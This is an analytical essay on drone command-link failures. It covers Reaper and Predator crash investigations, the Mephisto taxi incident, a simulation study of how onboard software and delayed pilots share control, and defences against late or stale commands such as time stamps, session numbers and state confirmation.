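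The crew also have to mute quickly. In the take-off accident of April 2015, a briefly restored link delivered a rudder command to a Predator. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link*, crews had an emergency procedure to prevent such interference, but the sensor operator was slow to carry it out. U.S. Air Force investigators counted the delay as one of three substantial contributing factors. In February 2016 the crew cut the link only after the spin had begun, and the aircraft did not recover.

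Muting the link cannot help an aircraft that is unable to fly its stored plan, as was the case at Nogales. General Atomics concluded that the Predator whose crew muted the link over Afghanistan in July 2011 had most likely suffered a catastrophic failure that disabled the data link and the flight controls together. A broken circuit board in the main control unit, or damage to the wires that powered the unit, could have cut the link. The U.S. Air Force could not establish the cause. The loss is therefore weak evidence on whether muting is a good rule for a working aircraft.

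The strongest objection to muting the command link applies when an aircraft has lost only its return link. Muting then gives up a link that still works and leaves the aircraft to follow a plan stored earlier. In May 2017 a Reaper crew lost the picture on final approach and cut the command link, as their procedure required. According to the investigators' account, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the aircraft followed an old emergency mission with its downlink transmitters switched off. Muting had removed the crew's remaining control, and they had no picture to help them find the aircraft again.

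Despite this risk, muting seems the better default at a safe height, provided the crew have kept the stored plan up to date. An aircraft on its emergency mission manages its own power and route, whereas one under blind command follows whatever the levers are set to. If the crew know the plan is dangerous and a radar controller can give them the aircraft's height and heading, it may be better to keep the command link and set the autopilot to hold a safe altitude.

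A crew that has to unmute without a picture can also use radar, by asking the controller for the aircraft's heading before and after. If the aircraft leaves its emergency route and turns towards the heading set on the console, the command link is working. In March 2016 the Predator made that turn while still within radar coverage.

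## An old emergency plan left on board: a Reaper in May 2017

On 6 May 2017, the crew of a Reaper cut its command link on final approach. The aircraft was carrying another crew's emergency mission. The control tower told the crew that the aircraft was flying away from the airfield. Nobody regained control, and it ran out of fuel and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the picture failed.

The U.S. Air Force investigators had no wreckage, but they had data logs from both crews' stations, a video recording of the pilot's display and testimony from the people involved. The sequence of events is therefore fairly certain, although some of the reasons for it are not.

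### Two crews, each with a plan

A landing crew at the airfield flew the take-off and landing by direct radio, and a mission crew elsewhere flew the rest by satellite. Each crew had its own emergency mission in case the link failed. The mission crew's plan was a series of waypoints from the mission area back to the airfield. The landing crew's plan would have kept the aircraft near the airfield, and their pilot had checked and saved it in the ground control station before taking over.

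The mission crew handed over the Reaper at 20:03:15 UTC. At 20:04:54 the landing pilot reached the emergency mission step in his checklist. He chose waypoint two as the point where the aircraft would join the route, selected the option to send the plan, and said aloud that it was sent. An instructor watched him do it.

General Atomics later established from the logs that the aircraft never received the plan, and the aircraft's route supports this. The investigators do not explain why the transmission failed. Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) blamed the radio interference that later cut off the picture, but the crew first saw static at 20:18:44, almost 14 minutes after the attempt to send the plan. The command link was working at 20:05:38, 44 seconds after the attempt, when the pilot used it to shut down the aircraft's satellite modem.

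### Edited, transmitted, received, in force

A stored plan goes through four states before it controls an aircraft, and the two crews' plans got to different points.

| State | Meaning | Landing crew's plan | Mission crew's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | The pilot has prepared or changed it at the station | Yes, and changed again during the descent | Yes, before the handover |
| Transmitted | The station has sent it | Once, judging by the pilot's display | Yes |
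| Received | The aircraft has stored it | Never | Yes |
| In force | The aircraft is flying it | Never | From about 20:26 until the crash |

The pilot could check only by looking for a message, "Emergency Mission Transmitting", which appeared briefly on his lower display and nowhere on the sensor operator's side. The checklist did not require him to look for it. He told investigators that he had looked and seen it, and the video recording shows it appearing once while he had control.

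He had therefore done slightly more than the checklist asked and still reached the wrong conclusion. The message showed that the station was transmitting a plan, but it would have looked the same whether or not the aircraft stored the plan. The board called the problem a failure to "successfully send" the plan, which blurs the difference between sending and receiving. The evidence suggests that the station sent the plan and the aircraft did not receive it.

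Pilots can see when most commands fail. If a command to lower the landing gear is lost, for example, the return link shows that the gear is still up. But a new emergency mission changes nothing the pilot can see until the command link fails, and by then it is too late to send another. Confirmation that the aircraft received the command is therefore more important here than for almost any other command.

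An emergency plan may not take effect as intended even after it reaches the aircraft. In January 2016, degraded flight software probably corrupted a Predator's emergency mission, according to the U.S. Air Force. After losing its command link, the aircraft flew towards an unplanned waypoint and altitude and gradually descended into the ground. In August 2017, a Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link and never attempted its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). A receipt issued when the plan was first loaded would not have revealed either failure.

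### The chances to send it again

The board counted three times the pilot could have sent his plan. The first was the attempt after the handover. The second was at 20:12:37, during the descent checklist, which called for setting the start point and sending the plan "as required". The third was at 20:13:02, when he changed the plan's altitude to 5,000 feet. Such a change reaches the aircraft only if the pilot sends the plan again, which the board found he was required to do. It found no evidence that he sent the plan the second or third time.

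The board thought the pilot probably believed the plan was already on board, and "as required" is a weak instruction to somebody who believes that. The board also thought he was distracted and under stress because he did not know the area. He had 76 hours on the Reaper and was on his second orientation flight there. The instructor had 859 hours but could check little from a message that appeared briefly on the pilot's display.

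At 20:20:40 the pilot changed the entry point from waypoint two to waypoint one and said that the emergency mission was "good". The board did not count this among the three occasions. General Atomics found that he had updated the entry point without uploading a new plan.

That change may explain why the Reaper flew towards the first waypoint of the mission crew's route when the link was cut. On the way home, the crew had kept moving their plan's entry point to a waypoint ahead of the aircraft, so it should have joined the route near its end, close to the airfield. Most likely, the landing pilot's new entry number reached the aircraft, which applied it to the only plan it had, the mission crew's. Although waypoint one was a sensible place to start in the landing pilot's plan, starting there in the mission crew's plan took the aircraft back towards the mission area.

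The board mentions the pilot's change immediately after describing the aircraft's heading, but it does not say that the change caused the heading. If the change did cause it, the aircraft was following a mixture of two crews' instructions that neither crew had intended.

### Why nobody could get it back

Interference between Reapers was common at this airfield, even when crews used properly separated frequencies. Shortly after 20:23 another Reaper powered up on the ground, and its crew set its transmitters to high power for their taxi checks. At 20:25:13 the landing crew's screens turned to static, when their aircraft was only three or four nautical miles from the ground antennas.

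The sensor operator twice asked the other crews by radio to switch to low power. The crew on the ground confirmed at 20:26:03 that they were on low power, 50 seconds after the picture was lost. The landing crew cut the command link within a minute of losing the picture, so they may have cut it just as the interference was ending. The picture might have come back if they had waited, but they would have been flying without it, and the U.S. Air Force had lost a Predator that way in February 2016.

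Once the command link was off, the Reaper climbed above 12,500 feet and left. Nobody could then recover it, for three reasons.

The first several waypoints of the mission crew's plan switched off the transmitters that the landing crew needed for their return link. This was standard practice among mission crews, presumably because an aircraft in the mission area is too far from the landing crew's antenna for its signal to be useful. The last waypoints switched the transmitters back on near the airfield. Because the aircraft joined the route at the start, it stopped transmitting while it was still close enough for the landing crew to receive its signal.

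The landing crew did not know this. They tried different antenna settings and turned the antenna by hand, and another crew tried from a second station. None of this could have restored the picture while the aircraft's transmitters were off. On a maintenance contractor's advice, they also tried to command the aircraft without a picture by pointing the antenna towards it and transmitting on its known frequencies. This did not establish a command link, and the investigators do not explain why.

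The instructor then asked the mission crew's unit to take the aircraft back by satellite. The crew who had flown it earlier were unavailable, so another crew went into a station and began the handover checklist. Before they could try to take control, they learned that the landing pilot had powered down the satellite modem. Only the landing crew could switch it on again, and doing so required the command link they had lost.

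The landing pilot broke no rule by shutting it down two minutes after the handover. The checklist did not require the shutdown until after landing, but landing crews commonly did it early to release the mission crew for other work and get ahead on their own checklists. This left each crew dependent on the other. The mission crew could not use the satellite until the landing crew restored their command link, and the landing crew could not see the aircraft until someone turned its transmitters back on.

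The plan itself would have turned them on if the fuel had lasted. When the mission crew moved the entry point forward on the way home, they left the waypoints behind it in place, which was also common practice. The stored route therefore ran far back into the mission area before returning to the airfield, and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to complete it. Its landing gear was also down, which added drag. Radar and another Reaper's camera tracked the aircraft, but nobody could intervene. It crashed at 22:38, still on the mission crew's route.

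### The board's findings

The board found two causes: interference from the Reaper on the ground, and the failure to get the landing crew's emergency mission to the aircraft after the handover. It also named two practices as substantially contributing factors. Landing crews shut down the satellite modem before landing, and mission crews did not delete old waypoints before handing over. The board did not list the message on the pilot's display or the plan's instruction to switch off the transmitters as a cause or contributing factor, although its account shows how much both mattered.

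The board's finding concerns an emergency plan that failed to reach the aircraft. This happened 20 minutes before the picture was lost, when both links were working and the pilot could easily have sent the plan again. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Released* gives a different second cause, the landing crew's unsuccessful attempt to recover the link, which points readers towards better ways of searching for a lost aircraft.

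### A receipt, an expiry or a second link

If the aircraft had reported which emergency mission it held, and the station had compared this with the pilot's version, the mismatch would have shown up within seconds of the first attempt. The pilot would then have had 20 minutes to try again, and a second attempt would probably have worked because the link was carrying his other commands. The board believed that with the landing crew's plan on board, the aircraft would have stayed in the area with its transmitters on, and the crew could have recovered it.

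The receipt would need to identify the contents of the plan. A bare "plan received" at 20:05 would have been out of date by 20:13, when the pilot changed the altitude. The receipt would also need to stay on the screen until the two versions matched, because a brief message is easy to miss. If the second attempt had also failed, the crew would at least have known that cutting the command link would send the aircraft along somebody else's route.

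Making the old plan expire at the handover is a less certain remedy, because the result depends on what an aircraft does without a plan. A Reaper lost in September 2023 gives some idea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, its starter-generator failed. Investigators found that it could still have flown home, but the crew thought it could not and set it to loiter over the sea near a US vessel. When the battery ran down, they lost contact. They had not set an emergency mission to take it back to its landing crew, so it circled for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel.

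Circling would have been much better in May 2017. The aircraft was within a few miles of its crew's antennas, and the crew would have had about two hours to re-establish the link. If the old plan had expired, the aircraft would therefore probably have survived, provided that an aircraft without a plan climbed to a safe height and circled there with its transmitters on. If it instead carried on with what it was doing, a Reaper on final approach would have flown into the ground.

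Expiry also leaves every aircraft without a proper plan from the handover until the next plan arrives. Designers could avoid this gap by keeping the old plan until the aircraft confirms the new one. But that rule would have changed nothing in May 2017, because the new plan never arrived and the old one would have stayed in place.

The third possibility is that the pilot leaves the satellite modem on. The board thought the mission crew might then have recovered the aircraft, and a crew was already at a station working through the checklist. They would probably have had to restore their picture first, because the landing checklist required the pilot to switch off the satellite return signal before landing even if he left the modem running. The aircraft had about 132 minutes of fuel left when it turned away. If it flew straight out, and the return leg took as long as the outward one, they had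 to turn it round within about 66 minutes. That was probably achievable, but the investigators do not say how long the second crew took to get ready.

A receipt looks like the best of the three, because it would have exposed the problem while both links worked and one more click could have fixed it. The satellite link would have helped only after the aircraft had left, and only if a second crew acted in time.

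The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) now requires pilots returning from beyond the landing crew's radio range, typically 70 nautical miles, to delete waypoints as they pass them until the whole emergency mission lies within that range. The rule applies even when the mission crew will land the aircraft by satellite, using the newer automatic landing system. If the mission crew had done this in May 2017, the old plan would have been a short route near the airfield, probably with the transmitters on for most of it. The aircraft would then have been recoverable even though the new plan never arrived.

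Under the same manual, units are to keep aircraft that are starting up off frequencies close to those of aircraft taking off or landing, and crews must check the status of the emergency mission at least once an hour. The landing crew in May 2017 had control for only 22 minutes before they lost the picture, so they could have followed the hourly rule without discovering which plan was on board.

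## When the pilot and the onboard software both act: Reapers on the runway

On 22 August 2023, a Reaper lost its command link on the runway after landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. Following its stored instructions, it went to full power and took off again by itself. The instructions suited the situation and were working, unlike the wrong stored plan that the Reaper lost in May 2017 was following. When the link came back, the engine went to idle because the pilot's throttle was still at idle. The aircraft stalled and hit the runway, a loss that the U.S. Air Force valued at $21.5 million.

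### Thirty-three seconds at Kanoya

The landing crew had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on the approach, so the pilot took over and landed it by hand.

| Time (UTC) | In the control station | The aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | The pilot pulls the throttle to ground idle, as the procedure requires | Touches down and slows |
| 02:02:14 | A loud beep, a red "uplink lost" warning, and the camera picture changes to infrared | Loses the command link and goes to full power |
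| 02:02:23 | The throttle is still at ground idle | Lifts off |
| 02:02:29 | The throttle is still at ground idle | Regains the command link, and the engine goes to idle |
| 02:02:33 | No change | Stops climbing and stalls |
| 02:02:40 | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and commands a steep climb | Is already falling, and the stall gets worse |
| 02:02:44 | The pilot is still trying to climb | Hits the runway, then veers off it |

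The software that took over, called high-speed lost-link logic, is meant to get a fast-moving aircraft away from the ground, people and buildings when the link fails during take-off or landing. The aircraft climbs on a preset heading, usually in line with the runway, to a preset altitude and then starts its emergency mission.

If the command link returns at any point, all of this logic resets. If the pilot was flying by hand before the outage, the aircraft immediately obeys the controls at the station, but if it was already flying autonomously, it does not revert to them. The abandoned automatic landing may therefore have mattered a great deal, though the board does not discuss this. An aircraft that was landing itself when the link failed would probably not have responded to the idle throttle six seconds after lift-off.

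Reaper landing crews have two standard ways to protect the aircraft during such an outage. The pilot can set the controls to match what the software is doing, which here meant full throttle and a climb. Or the crew can switch off the ground data terminal, the antenna unit that transmits their commands, to keep the link from returning before they are ready. The sensor operator is supposed to check the pilot's throttle and pitch settings. This crew did none of these things in the 15 seconds between losing the link and regaining it.

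The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper and was qualified to instruct. Link problems had occurred daily during the deployment, and the cockpit transcript shows that the pilot knew disconnecting the terminal was an option. But the recordings indicate that the crew did not realise the lost-link logic had started, although they could see that the aircraft was going around.

The board classified this as an overlooked warning, which it defines as one that somebody perceives and understands but treats as less urgent than another threat. That definition is hard to reconcile with a crew who did not know which software was flying their aircraft. They may have noticed the take-off without connecting it to the lost link. If so, they had no reason to think their idle throttle was about to matter.

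General Atomics traced the poor link to several faults. A damaged connector had almost disabled the cable to one of the aircraft's antennas, so the crew had to use an antenna arrangement less suited to landing. The ground terminal was misaligned and its fibre-optic connections were degraded. The company could not determine how the link came back, and a crew in the station had even less chance of predicting when it would.

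According to the board, the causes were the loss of the command link and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure. It did not count the reset rule as a cause or contributing factor. But if the link had stayed down for another minute, the aircraft would probably have completed its climb, since nothing in the board's account suggests the software or engine was failing.

### A brief return during take-off

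The Predator that ran off a runway in April 2015 had similar software, which took over above 40 knots. The command link failed about 20 seconds into the take-off roll, just after the aircraft passed that speed. According to the U.S. Air Force, the aircraft was drifting left and the pilot was correcting with right rudder. The aircraft did not respond because his commands were no longer reaching it, so he added more right rudder.

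When the link briefly returned, the aircraft received all of that rudder input at once, along with a command to idle the throttle, and swerved right. The pilot countered with left rudder, but the link failed again. The software then restored full power and centred the nose wheel, which left the aircraft heading off the runway at about 30 degrees with too little steering to correct its course.

At Kanoya, the harmful command was left over from the landing. The Predator pilot gave his harmful command during the outage, while trying to correct a real drift. An instruction to match the software's settings would have been difficult to follow in those few seconds, and the crew needed to stop transmitting instead.

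The pilot recognised this within two seconds and called for the command link to be turned off. He had to repeat the call twice and tell the sensor operator to "Get up" before the operator stood and turned off the terminal, about eight seconds after the lost-link logic started. The sensor operator had spent 97 per cent of their flight hours on missions away from the airfield, where the pilot turns off the link from an on-screen menu. This was the sensor operator's first unsupervised launch.

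The Predator accident is a reason not to depend on the crew to block a returning signal. Software that ignored a link until it had been stable for a few seconds would have blocked the rudder command without anyone having to reach a switch. Waiting for a stable link would not have been enough at Kanoya, though. The idle throttle stalled the Reaper four seconds after its link returned, and the lever stayed at idle for another seven seconds.

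In September 2020, a Reaper slowing after landing in Kuwait lost its uplink because another crew had tried to launch a Reaper on the same frequency, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. The landing aircraft turned left without a command, ran off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

### Cutting a link that worked

Switching off the ground terminal would probably have saved the Reaper at Kanoya, but seven months earlier the same action had made it impossible to control another Reaper.

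On 18 January 2023 a Reaper on loan from the Air Force was taking off from Victorville, California, under the control of a contractor's crew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024), the angle-of-attack gauge, which shows the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, read between 6.5 and 7 degrees on the ground when it should have read minus one. The pilot and crew chief missed this in their checks.

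As the aircraft gathered speed, the reading set off warnings. By then the aircraft had reached 78 knots, the speed at which the pilot is supposed to lift the nose. The sensor operator, who had not called out that speed, now called for the crew to abandon the take-off. As the aircraft left the ground, the pilot said "Kill the GDT" (the ground data terminal). The aircraft never climbed above 18 feet. It hit the runway and veered off to the left, and its landing gear collapsed.

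Investigators considered the decision to cut the link the primary cause. They repeated the take-off in a simulator with the link left on. The simulated aircraft still stalled and hit the runway hard, but they kept control of it until it stopped. This supports keeping the link on, but it does not show that the flight would have continued safely or that the aircraft would have escaped damage. Unlike the crew, the investigators also knew what was coming.

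Air Combat Command's press release, *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, attributes the crash to pilot error that led to the operator losing connectivity. This wording makes the loss of the link sound accidental, but the crew had turned it off.

Muting the link blocks well-timed commands as well as badly timed ones. It is a sensible default when the aircraft is at a safe height, but the Victorville aircraft was too low. Its link was also working, so cutting it removed the crew's only means of correcting the aircraft's path.

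### The Mephisto: leaving automatic mode without an outage

A pilot and the software can also conflict when the link is working normally. On 19 June 2020, a pilot lost control of a small jet-powered drone called the Mephisto while it was taxiing on an airfield near Tara, Queensland. The drone weighed up to 35 kilograms and could fly at up to 165 knots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control during taxi, involving RF Designs Mephisto, remotely piloted aircraft* (2022) traces the event to one click of a switch.

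The aircraft had just landed itself after a test flight. The pilot wanted to return it to manual mode and taxi it to the hangar. The switch for automatic mode had three positions, two of them "on" and one "off". The pilot moved it one position instead of two, so the aircraft stayed in automatic mode.

The operator had recently changed this layout. The switch used to have two "off" positions and one "on", which made it easier to turn off automatic mode accidentally while the aircraft was out of sight. The new layout reduced that risk but made it easier to leave the mode on by mistake after landing.

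There were signs that the mode had not changed. The flaps stayed down although the controller was set to retract them, and the pilot remembered feeling only one click. The ATSB thought fatigue was the most likely reason the pilot missed these signs. The pilot had been working 12 to 14 hours a day and was also in charge of monitoring the crew for fatigue.

To start taxiing, Mephisto pilots normally pushed the throttle fully forward, waited six or seven seconds for the engine to build up thrust, and then eased it back. But in automatic mode, the software treated a throttle setting above 90 per cent during landing as a command to abort. It applied full power and did not respond to the pilot's attempts to slow down. It was set to pitch the aircraft up and climb on its current heading.

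The aircraft was now moving towards the pilot and nearby observers. The pilot thought about grabbing it but decided it was moving too fast. He or she then toggled the mode switch, regained control and steered the aircraft across the runway into a fence. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

The throttle lever had opposite effects in this case and at Kanoya. Leaving it at idle on the Reaper cancelled a go-around that the aircraft needed, whereas pulling it back on the Mephisto could not cancel an unwanted one. Neither pilot correctly understood which program was active or how the lever would affect it.

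The Mephisto had a system that could cut its engine, but only the operator in the hangar could activate it by hand. The ATSB considered there was no time to request this by radio. Afterwards, the operator fitted two-position mode switches and gave the pilot a guarded switch that restores manual mode and shuts down the engine. Crews now turn off the engine on the runway and push the aircraft back to the hangar.

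### How long should the software wait?

A similar problem arises when the aircraft might collide with another and the pilot's commands arrive late. The onboard software can avoid the other aircraft immediately, or wait for the pilot's decision and risk leaving too little time. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, Tabassum and Bai (2021) designed a program to make that choice and tested it in 10,000 simulated encounters.

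They first calculated how long the aircraft could afford to wait in different situations. Their method is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities. Every second, the aircraft can wait or evade. Evading scores zero, and waiting for one second scores:

1 − min(1220 ÷ h, 122 ÷ v)

Here *h* is the horizontal distance by which the aircraft are expected to miss each other and *v* is their vertical separation, both in metres. If *h* is 2,440 and *v* is 244, waiting scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is better than evading. If *h* is 610 and *v* is 61, waiting scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the aircraft should evade. Because the formula uses the smaller of the two ratios, an aircraft passing directly overhead at a great height does not trigger an evasion. The model also accounts for the likely scores of later seconds.

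The resulting map gives waiting times for different positions and speeds, ranging from 1 to 40 seconds, with most between 5 and 10. During an encounter, the program waits for the pilot only if the map gives at least four seconds and the aircraft are not on course to come too close within a set period. Otherwise, the onboard system takes over.

When a late command arrives, the program checks whether it is still safe, and if so, the aircraft carries it out. If the pilot has ordered a left turn that is no longer sharp enough, the program looks for a safe left turn, then for any safe horizontal manoeuvre, and finally for any safe manoeuvre. Tabassum and Bai call this blending.

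The table compares two groups of simulations in which the delay varied around an average of about five seconds.

| Measure | Onboard system takes over at once | Waiting and blending |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to give the onboard system control | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
| Times the onboard system overrode an available pilot command | 7,564 | 0 |
| Pilot commands that the program adjusted | 0 | 68,019 |

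Across the groups that used blending, about 84 per cent of the adjusted commands kept both the plane and the direction the pilot had chosen, and the rest kept only the plane. No simulation produced a near mid-air collision.

The evidence on safety is less clear. Tabassum and Bai give the probability of the aircraft coming too close as 2.36 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour without waiting and 2.81 × 10⁻⁷ with it, an increase of about 19 per cent. They also write that the group with waiting had the fewest such encounters. Both could be true if those encounters lasted longer, because the probability is based on points sampled along the flight path.

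The paper calculates both figures by dividing the share of sampled points at which the aircraft were too close by the 667 hours simulated, so neither is a true rate per flight hour. Simulating twice as many similar encounters would halve the figures without any change in safety. Every group had at least one such event, and one event in 667 hours would be about 1.5 per thousand hours, thousands of times higher than the published figures. That rate would not be a forecast for ordinary flying either, because real aircraft spend much less of their time in dangerous encounters. The published figures are still useful for comparing the groups, but not for classifying the risk as "remote", as the paper does.

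Instead of human pilots, the simulation used a model of pilot decisions that selected manoeuvres with DAIDALUS, an avoidance program that was also part of the simulated system. The modelled pilot and the onboard system may therefore have agreed more often than a real pilot and aircraft would. The delays were also short, between 0.2 and 10 seconds, so a command usually arrived if the onboard system waited. In an outage of several minutes, waiting would only use up the time available to evade.

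The safety check could also screen the first commands after an outage. At Kanoya, such a check would probably have rejected an idle throttle just after lift-off. Blending would have helped less. The software can still infer what the pilot wants from a late order to turn left, but this throttle setting was left over from the landing and didn't reflect what the pilot wanted during the climb.

### Which command should prevail?

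The simplest rule is that the pilot's commands always override the software's. A manually flown Reaper follows this rule after an outage, and the best argument for it is that software can act on false information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *confused predator* describes a Predator that leaked engine coolant, leaving a temperature sensor exposed to the air. The engine computer treated the reading as a cold start, overrode the pilot and enriched the fuel mixture. The crew had diagnosed the problem correctly and were heading for the nearest airfield, but they had to make a forced landing at sea. A pilot who could overrule the computer might have kept the engine running longer.

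Kanoya is the clearest case against this rule. The aircraft responded to a lever's position as if it were the pilot's current decision, but the pilot had set the lever for a landing that was no longer taking place.

Under another rule, the software finishes a critical manoeuvre before it gives up control. This suits a go-around, which is brief and leaves little room for error. At Kanoya, the aircraft would have kept full power until it reached its preset altitude, and the crew would have had time to set their controls. The Predator in April 2015 would have ignored the rudder command, but its steering was weak, so it might still have drifted off the runway.

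But software can start a critical manoeuvre in the wrong circumstances. If the Mephisto's program had blocked the pilot's commands until it finished its aborted landing, the pilot could not have steered the aircraft away from the people watching. Any such rule needs to include an override that the pilot can reach in seconds.

The third possibility is that the pilot must ask for control. The onboard software then keeps control after the link returns, so the crew can check the aircraft's state and match their controls to it before taking over. Crews can already get a similar delay by switching off the ground terminal, since the aircraft cannot receive their commands until the terminal is back on. A request built into the software would be better because the link could stay on and the crew would not have to stop an unwanted transfer in a hurry.

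The request takes time, however. At the rate the Reaper was falling after the failed handover of November 2015, it would have lost at least another 650 feet during a five-second delay. Asking for control also does not guarantee that the controls are set correctly, as the Nogales crash showed.

When a vehicle has two control stations, one may also have to release control before the other can take it. A request for control is of little use if the first station can delay the transfer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* covers the loss of a large surveillance drone in North Dakota in August 2021. After a workstation locked up, a pilot at another station failed to cut that station's control link promptly. Investigators listed this delay as a cause, along with errors by the crew trying to land the drone.

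When an aircraft has just lost its link near the ground, the safest default seems to be for the software to continue the climb until the pilot asks for control. The software should then check that the pilot's throttle and pitch settings will not cause a stall. The pilot should also have an immediate override in case the software is wrong.

A separate, guarded switch would be a safer way for the pilot to request control than moving the flight controls, although moving the controls is quick and familiar. If any movement counted as a request, the aircraft at Kanoya would have kept climbing until the pilot pushed the throttle forward. In April 2015, however, the pilot was moving the rudder throughout the outage, so the aircraft would have accepted the command that sent it off the runway. The Mephisto's new switch is a reasonable model for the guard, but on an aircraft in flight the switch should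 give the pilot control without shutting down the engine.

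## Late, repeated and stored commands: how software decides what to obey

Any rule about whether the pilot or the software should prevail assumes that an order reaching the vehicle is what the pilot wants now. The idle throttle at Kanoya showed that this assumption can be wrong. Old orders can also reach a vehicle from queues, relays and stored plans. The software needs a way to recognise old orders, and a check that stops one kind can let another through.

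### Five ways an old order takes effect

An order can wait in a queue at the control station. If the operator presses a button while the link is down, the station keeps the message and sends it when the link returns. Queued orders are the easiest kind to deal with because they have not yet left the station. The station can delete the queue when the link fails, or show it to the operator, who decides which orders still apply.

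A relay, such as a satellite terminal or a network server, can also store an order it cannot yet deliver. The operator may not know the order is there and usually cannot delete it, so the vehicle has to recognize it as old when it arrives.

Other old orders are repeats. The vehicle carries out an order, but its acknowledgement never reaches the station, so the station sends the order again. The repeat changes nothing if the order was "climb to 1,500 metres", but if it was "climb another 500 metres", the aircraft ends up 500 metres too high.

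Levers cause a different problem, because the station sends their positions continuously. If the messages stop, the vehicle may keep applying the last position it received. When the messages resume, they are new, but they carry the lever's current position, which the operator may have set before the outage and forgotten.

Finally, the vehicle may store the order as a plan, like the emergency mission that led a Reaper away from its airfield in May 2017. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes an option that makes a small aircraft jump to a numbered waypoint in its loaded mission when it loses contact with the ground station, then continue from there. A pilot who loads a new mission without checking that number could send the aircraft to the wrong place.

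### An order to climb that arrives 90 seconds late

The following example is invented. An aircraft is flying towards a ridge at 1,000 metres when its link fails.

| Time | At the control station | The aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The operator orders a climb to 1,500 metres to clear the ridge | Loses its link before the order arrives, and a relay stores the order |
| 10 seconds | The display shows a lost link | Turns for home at 1,000 metres when its timer runs out |
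| 50 seconds | The operator tells air traffic control that the aircraft is returning at 1,000 metres, and the controller sends another aircraft across its path at 1,400 metres | Flies away from the ridge |
| 90 seconds | The link returns | Receives the order to climb |

If the software has no defence against late commands, the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. The operator may not connect the climb with a command that seemed to have been lost a minute and a half earlier.

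A time limit prevents the aircraft from acting on late orders. The station stamps each order with the time, and the aircraft rejects any order more than, say, 15 seconds old, wherever it was held up. The limit has to allow for ordinary delays, or the aircraft will reject good orders sent over a slow satellite link.

Sequence numbers only partly help here. The station numbers its orders, and the aircraft refuses any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. If the climb is order 41 and the aircraft last accepted order 40, it will climb. It would refuse a second copy of order 41. It would also refuse the first copy if order 42, to stay at 1,000 metres, had already arrived by another route.

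A session number works better. The station and the aircraft agree on a new number each time they connect, and every order carries it. Suppose the climb order belongs to session 7, and the aircraft ends that session when its timer runs out at 10 seconds. If the order arrives at 90 seconds, the aircraft refuses it, even if its clock disagrees with the station's. The aircraft has to end the session itself, because if it waits for the station to open session 8, the relay may deliver the old order first. An order delayed by only eight seconds would still be accepted, but the aircraft would not yet have turned for home.

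The station must attach the time and session number when the operator gives the order. If it attaches them when it sends the message, an order that has waited in the station's queue for 90 seconds will look new and pass both checks.

Whether a command is harmless when repeated depends mostly on its wording, which is why "climb to" a given altitude is safer than "climb another" given distance. This wording protects against retransmission, but in this example a single late copy is enough to cause a conflict.

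The last defence is to confirm the aircraft's state before the first order. When the link returns, the aircraft reports that it is flying home at 1,000 metres and rejects every order until the operator acknowledges the report. The aircraft must enforce this rule itself, because a check at the station alone would not stop the relay's copy. It must also discard the orders it rejects, or it might carry out the climb as soon as the operator acknowledges the report.

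Of these defences, only confirmation helps much when a lever is in the wrong position. Messages from the idle throttle at Kanoya would have had a current time, the next sequence number and, after a proper reconnection, the right session number. Confirmation would have helped only if the operator or the software had compared the aircraft's state with the lever positions.

### How a wrong clock defeats a time limit

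The aircraft calculates an order's age by subtracting the time stamp from the time on its own clock. If its clock is *d* seconds behind the station's, then:

apparent age = true age − *d*

The order to climb is really 90 seconds old. If the aircraft's clock is 80 seconds slow, the order appears to be 10 seconds old and falls within the 15-second limit. If the clock is 20 seconds fast, an order that took one second to arrive appears to be 21 seconds old, and the aircraft rejects everything the operator sends.

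A clock that restarted with the wrong time or a mix-up between time standards could cause errors this large. GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time. If the station stamps its orders in UTC and the aircraft compares them with uncorrected GPS time, every order looks at least 18 seconds old. If the station uses GPS time and the aircraft uses UTC, the aircraft accepts orders up to 33 seconds old. Ordinary drift is an unlikely cause, since even a cheap quartz clock usually gains or loses no more than a few seconds a day.

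A longer limit prevents some wrongful refusals but lets in older orders. Suppose the two clocks agree to within *e* seconds, a normal order takes up to *t* seconds to arrive, and the designer wants to refuse every order at least *A* seconds old. The limit *L* must then satisfy:

*t* + *e* ≤ *L* < *A* − *e*

If *t* is 1 and *A* is 15, such a limit exists only if the clocks agree to within less than seven seconds.

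A designer can avoid comparing clocks by having the aircraft send out a new number every second. The station copies the latest number it has received into each order, and the aircraft refuses any order whose number it issued more than 15 seconds ago. Only the aircraft's clock matters, and it just has to measure short intervals. The order to climb would carry a number at least 90 seconds old, so the aircraft would refuse it.

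This method requires a working return link, so an operator who can send commands but not receive data soon loses control. This would have helped in March 2016, when a Predator kept following commands from a console whose crew could not see it. Without fresh numbers from the aircraft, the console's commands would have expired. The Predator would then probably have flown its emergency mission, provided it treated a lack of valid commands as a lost link. But a pilot could no longer choose to keep a command link without a picture because the stored plan is dangerous.

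### What ArduPilot and PX4 do when the signal returns

ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source autopilot programs used on many small uncrewed vehicles. Both call an automatic response to a fault a "failsafe". Operators can change many of the settings, so two vehicles with the same software may behave differently.

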